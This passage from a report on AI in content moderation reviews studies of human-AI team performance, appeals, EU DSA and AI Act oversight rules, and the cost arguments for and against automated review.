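Another option is to show reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing raters the AI's search results and selected evidence made them more accurate on the cases they received, and raised the accuracy of the whole system from 89.3% to 91.3%. Most other forms of AI help did not make raters more accurate on those cases.

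### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the team did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example of a decision task on which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%.

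An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, suggests why. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams of people and AI did better than the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. A likely explanation is that the stronger member is also better at recognising when to trust the other.

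*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people working with an AI generally did better than either did alone. Reviewers checked whether requests for a court ruling against a defendant who had not responded met a list of legal requirements. People alone did worse than the AI on every requirement. When they had the AI's help, they sometimes followed bad advice, but they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad.

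These averages don't settle whether referral works. Many of the experiments gave a person AI help with a whole task, whereas referral gives some cases to the AI and others to people. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, which favours referral, but other differences between the studies could explain this. The results also varied widely. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks.

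### Appeals

An appeal lets the affected person supply facts that the monitor lacked, such as the purpose of a quotation. It can correct a false alarm but can't catch a disguised post that the monitor missed, because the sender has no reason to appeal.

Appeals are also a poor measure of a monitor's errors. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 20% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the other users do, the platform receives 65 appeals. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they restore only 20 posts and leave 80 wrongly removed. The success rate of appeals is 31%, although 10% of the removals were wrong. If the platform made appealing harder, it would receive fewer appeals even if the monitor made just as many mistakes.

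### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has applied in full since 17 February 2024, according to Prighter's *Entry into force and application* (2025). Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires suitably qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints about moderation, and forbids platforms from leaving those decisions entirely to software. The article covers only complaints, so it does not stop a platform from making the original decision automatically. Supervision may also amount to less than a person reading each complaint.

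The European Commission has used the DSA to make complaints easier. On 30 November 2026, it made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Meta has four months to simplify how users report illegal posts and challenge its decisions. The reporting tool must be at most two clicks away, instead of 11 to 20. Stroebele Romero, in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), calls the improvements superficial and notes that they do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

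The EU's AI Act contains a broader duty of human oversight that does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

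Two checkers catch more false matches if they work separately. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both, compared with 10% if the second checker simply follows the first.

An amending law of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the DSA matters more to social media platforms.

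### The case for more automation and its critics

The simplest argument for referring fewer cases is the number of posts. Bluesky receives about 3.7 million a day. If 5% were referred to a person and each review took a minute, the company would need about 385 people working eight-hour shifts every day. A service with 2 billion posts a day would need more than 200,000 people. At $20 an hour, each review would cost about 33 cents, while Gemini judged posts in ModerationBench for about one cent each.

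The referral rule implies that better monitors should refer fewer cases. As a model improves, more of its probabilities approach 0 or 1, and reviewers have to be more accurate to improve on its decisions. Automation also spares moderators some distressing material, a benefit that even a critic such as EFF acknowledges. A platform could include that distress in *r*.

Tonneau and colleagues argue that companies can afford far more human review than they pay for. In their simulation, preventing 80% of engagement with English-language hate speech would cost about 1.3% of the platform's global revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. Covering all eight languages would cost 7.9%, which is much harder to justify. The researchers probably overestimated how long each review takes, so the true costs may be lower, and a classifier that ranked posts better would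 reduce them further.

Writing for EFF in July 2026, York and McSherry made eight recommendations. They want automated systems to help human moderators, not replace them, and they want human moderators to decide appeals promptly. They also ask companies to disclose when they use automation and to audit it for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. Two recommendations ask lawmakers not to effectively force platforms to automate and not to dictate their technical design. A law that required very fast removal of illegal posts could effectively force platforms to automate, because only software could meet the deadline.

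The Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of LLMs in content moderation on 1 October 2026. Its call for public comments, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), asks how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when systems should pass cases to people, and how companies should handle appeals and test their models. In its response, CyberWell suggests that LLMs could handle large volumes of posts and leave human teams more time for complex cases. The board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.
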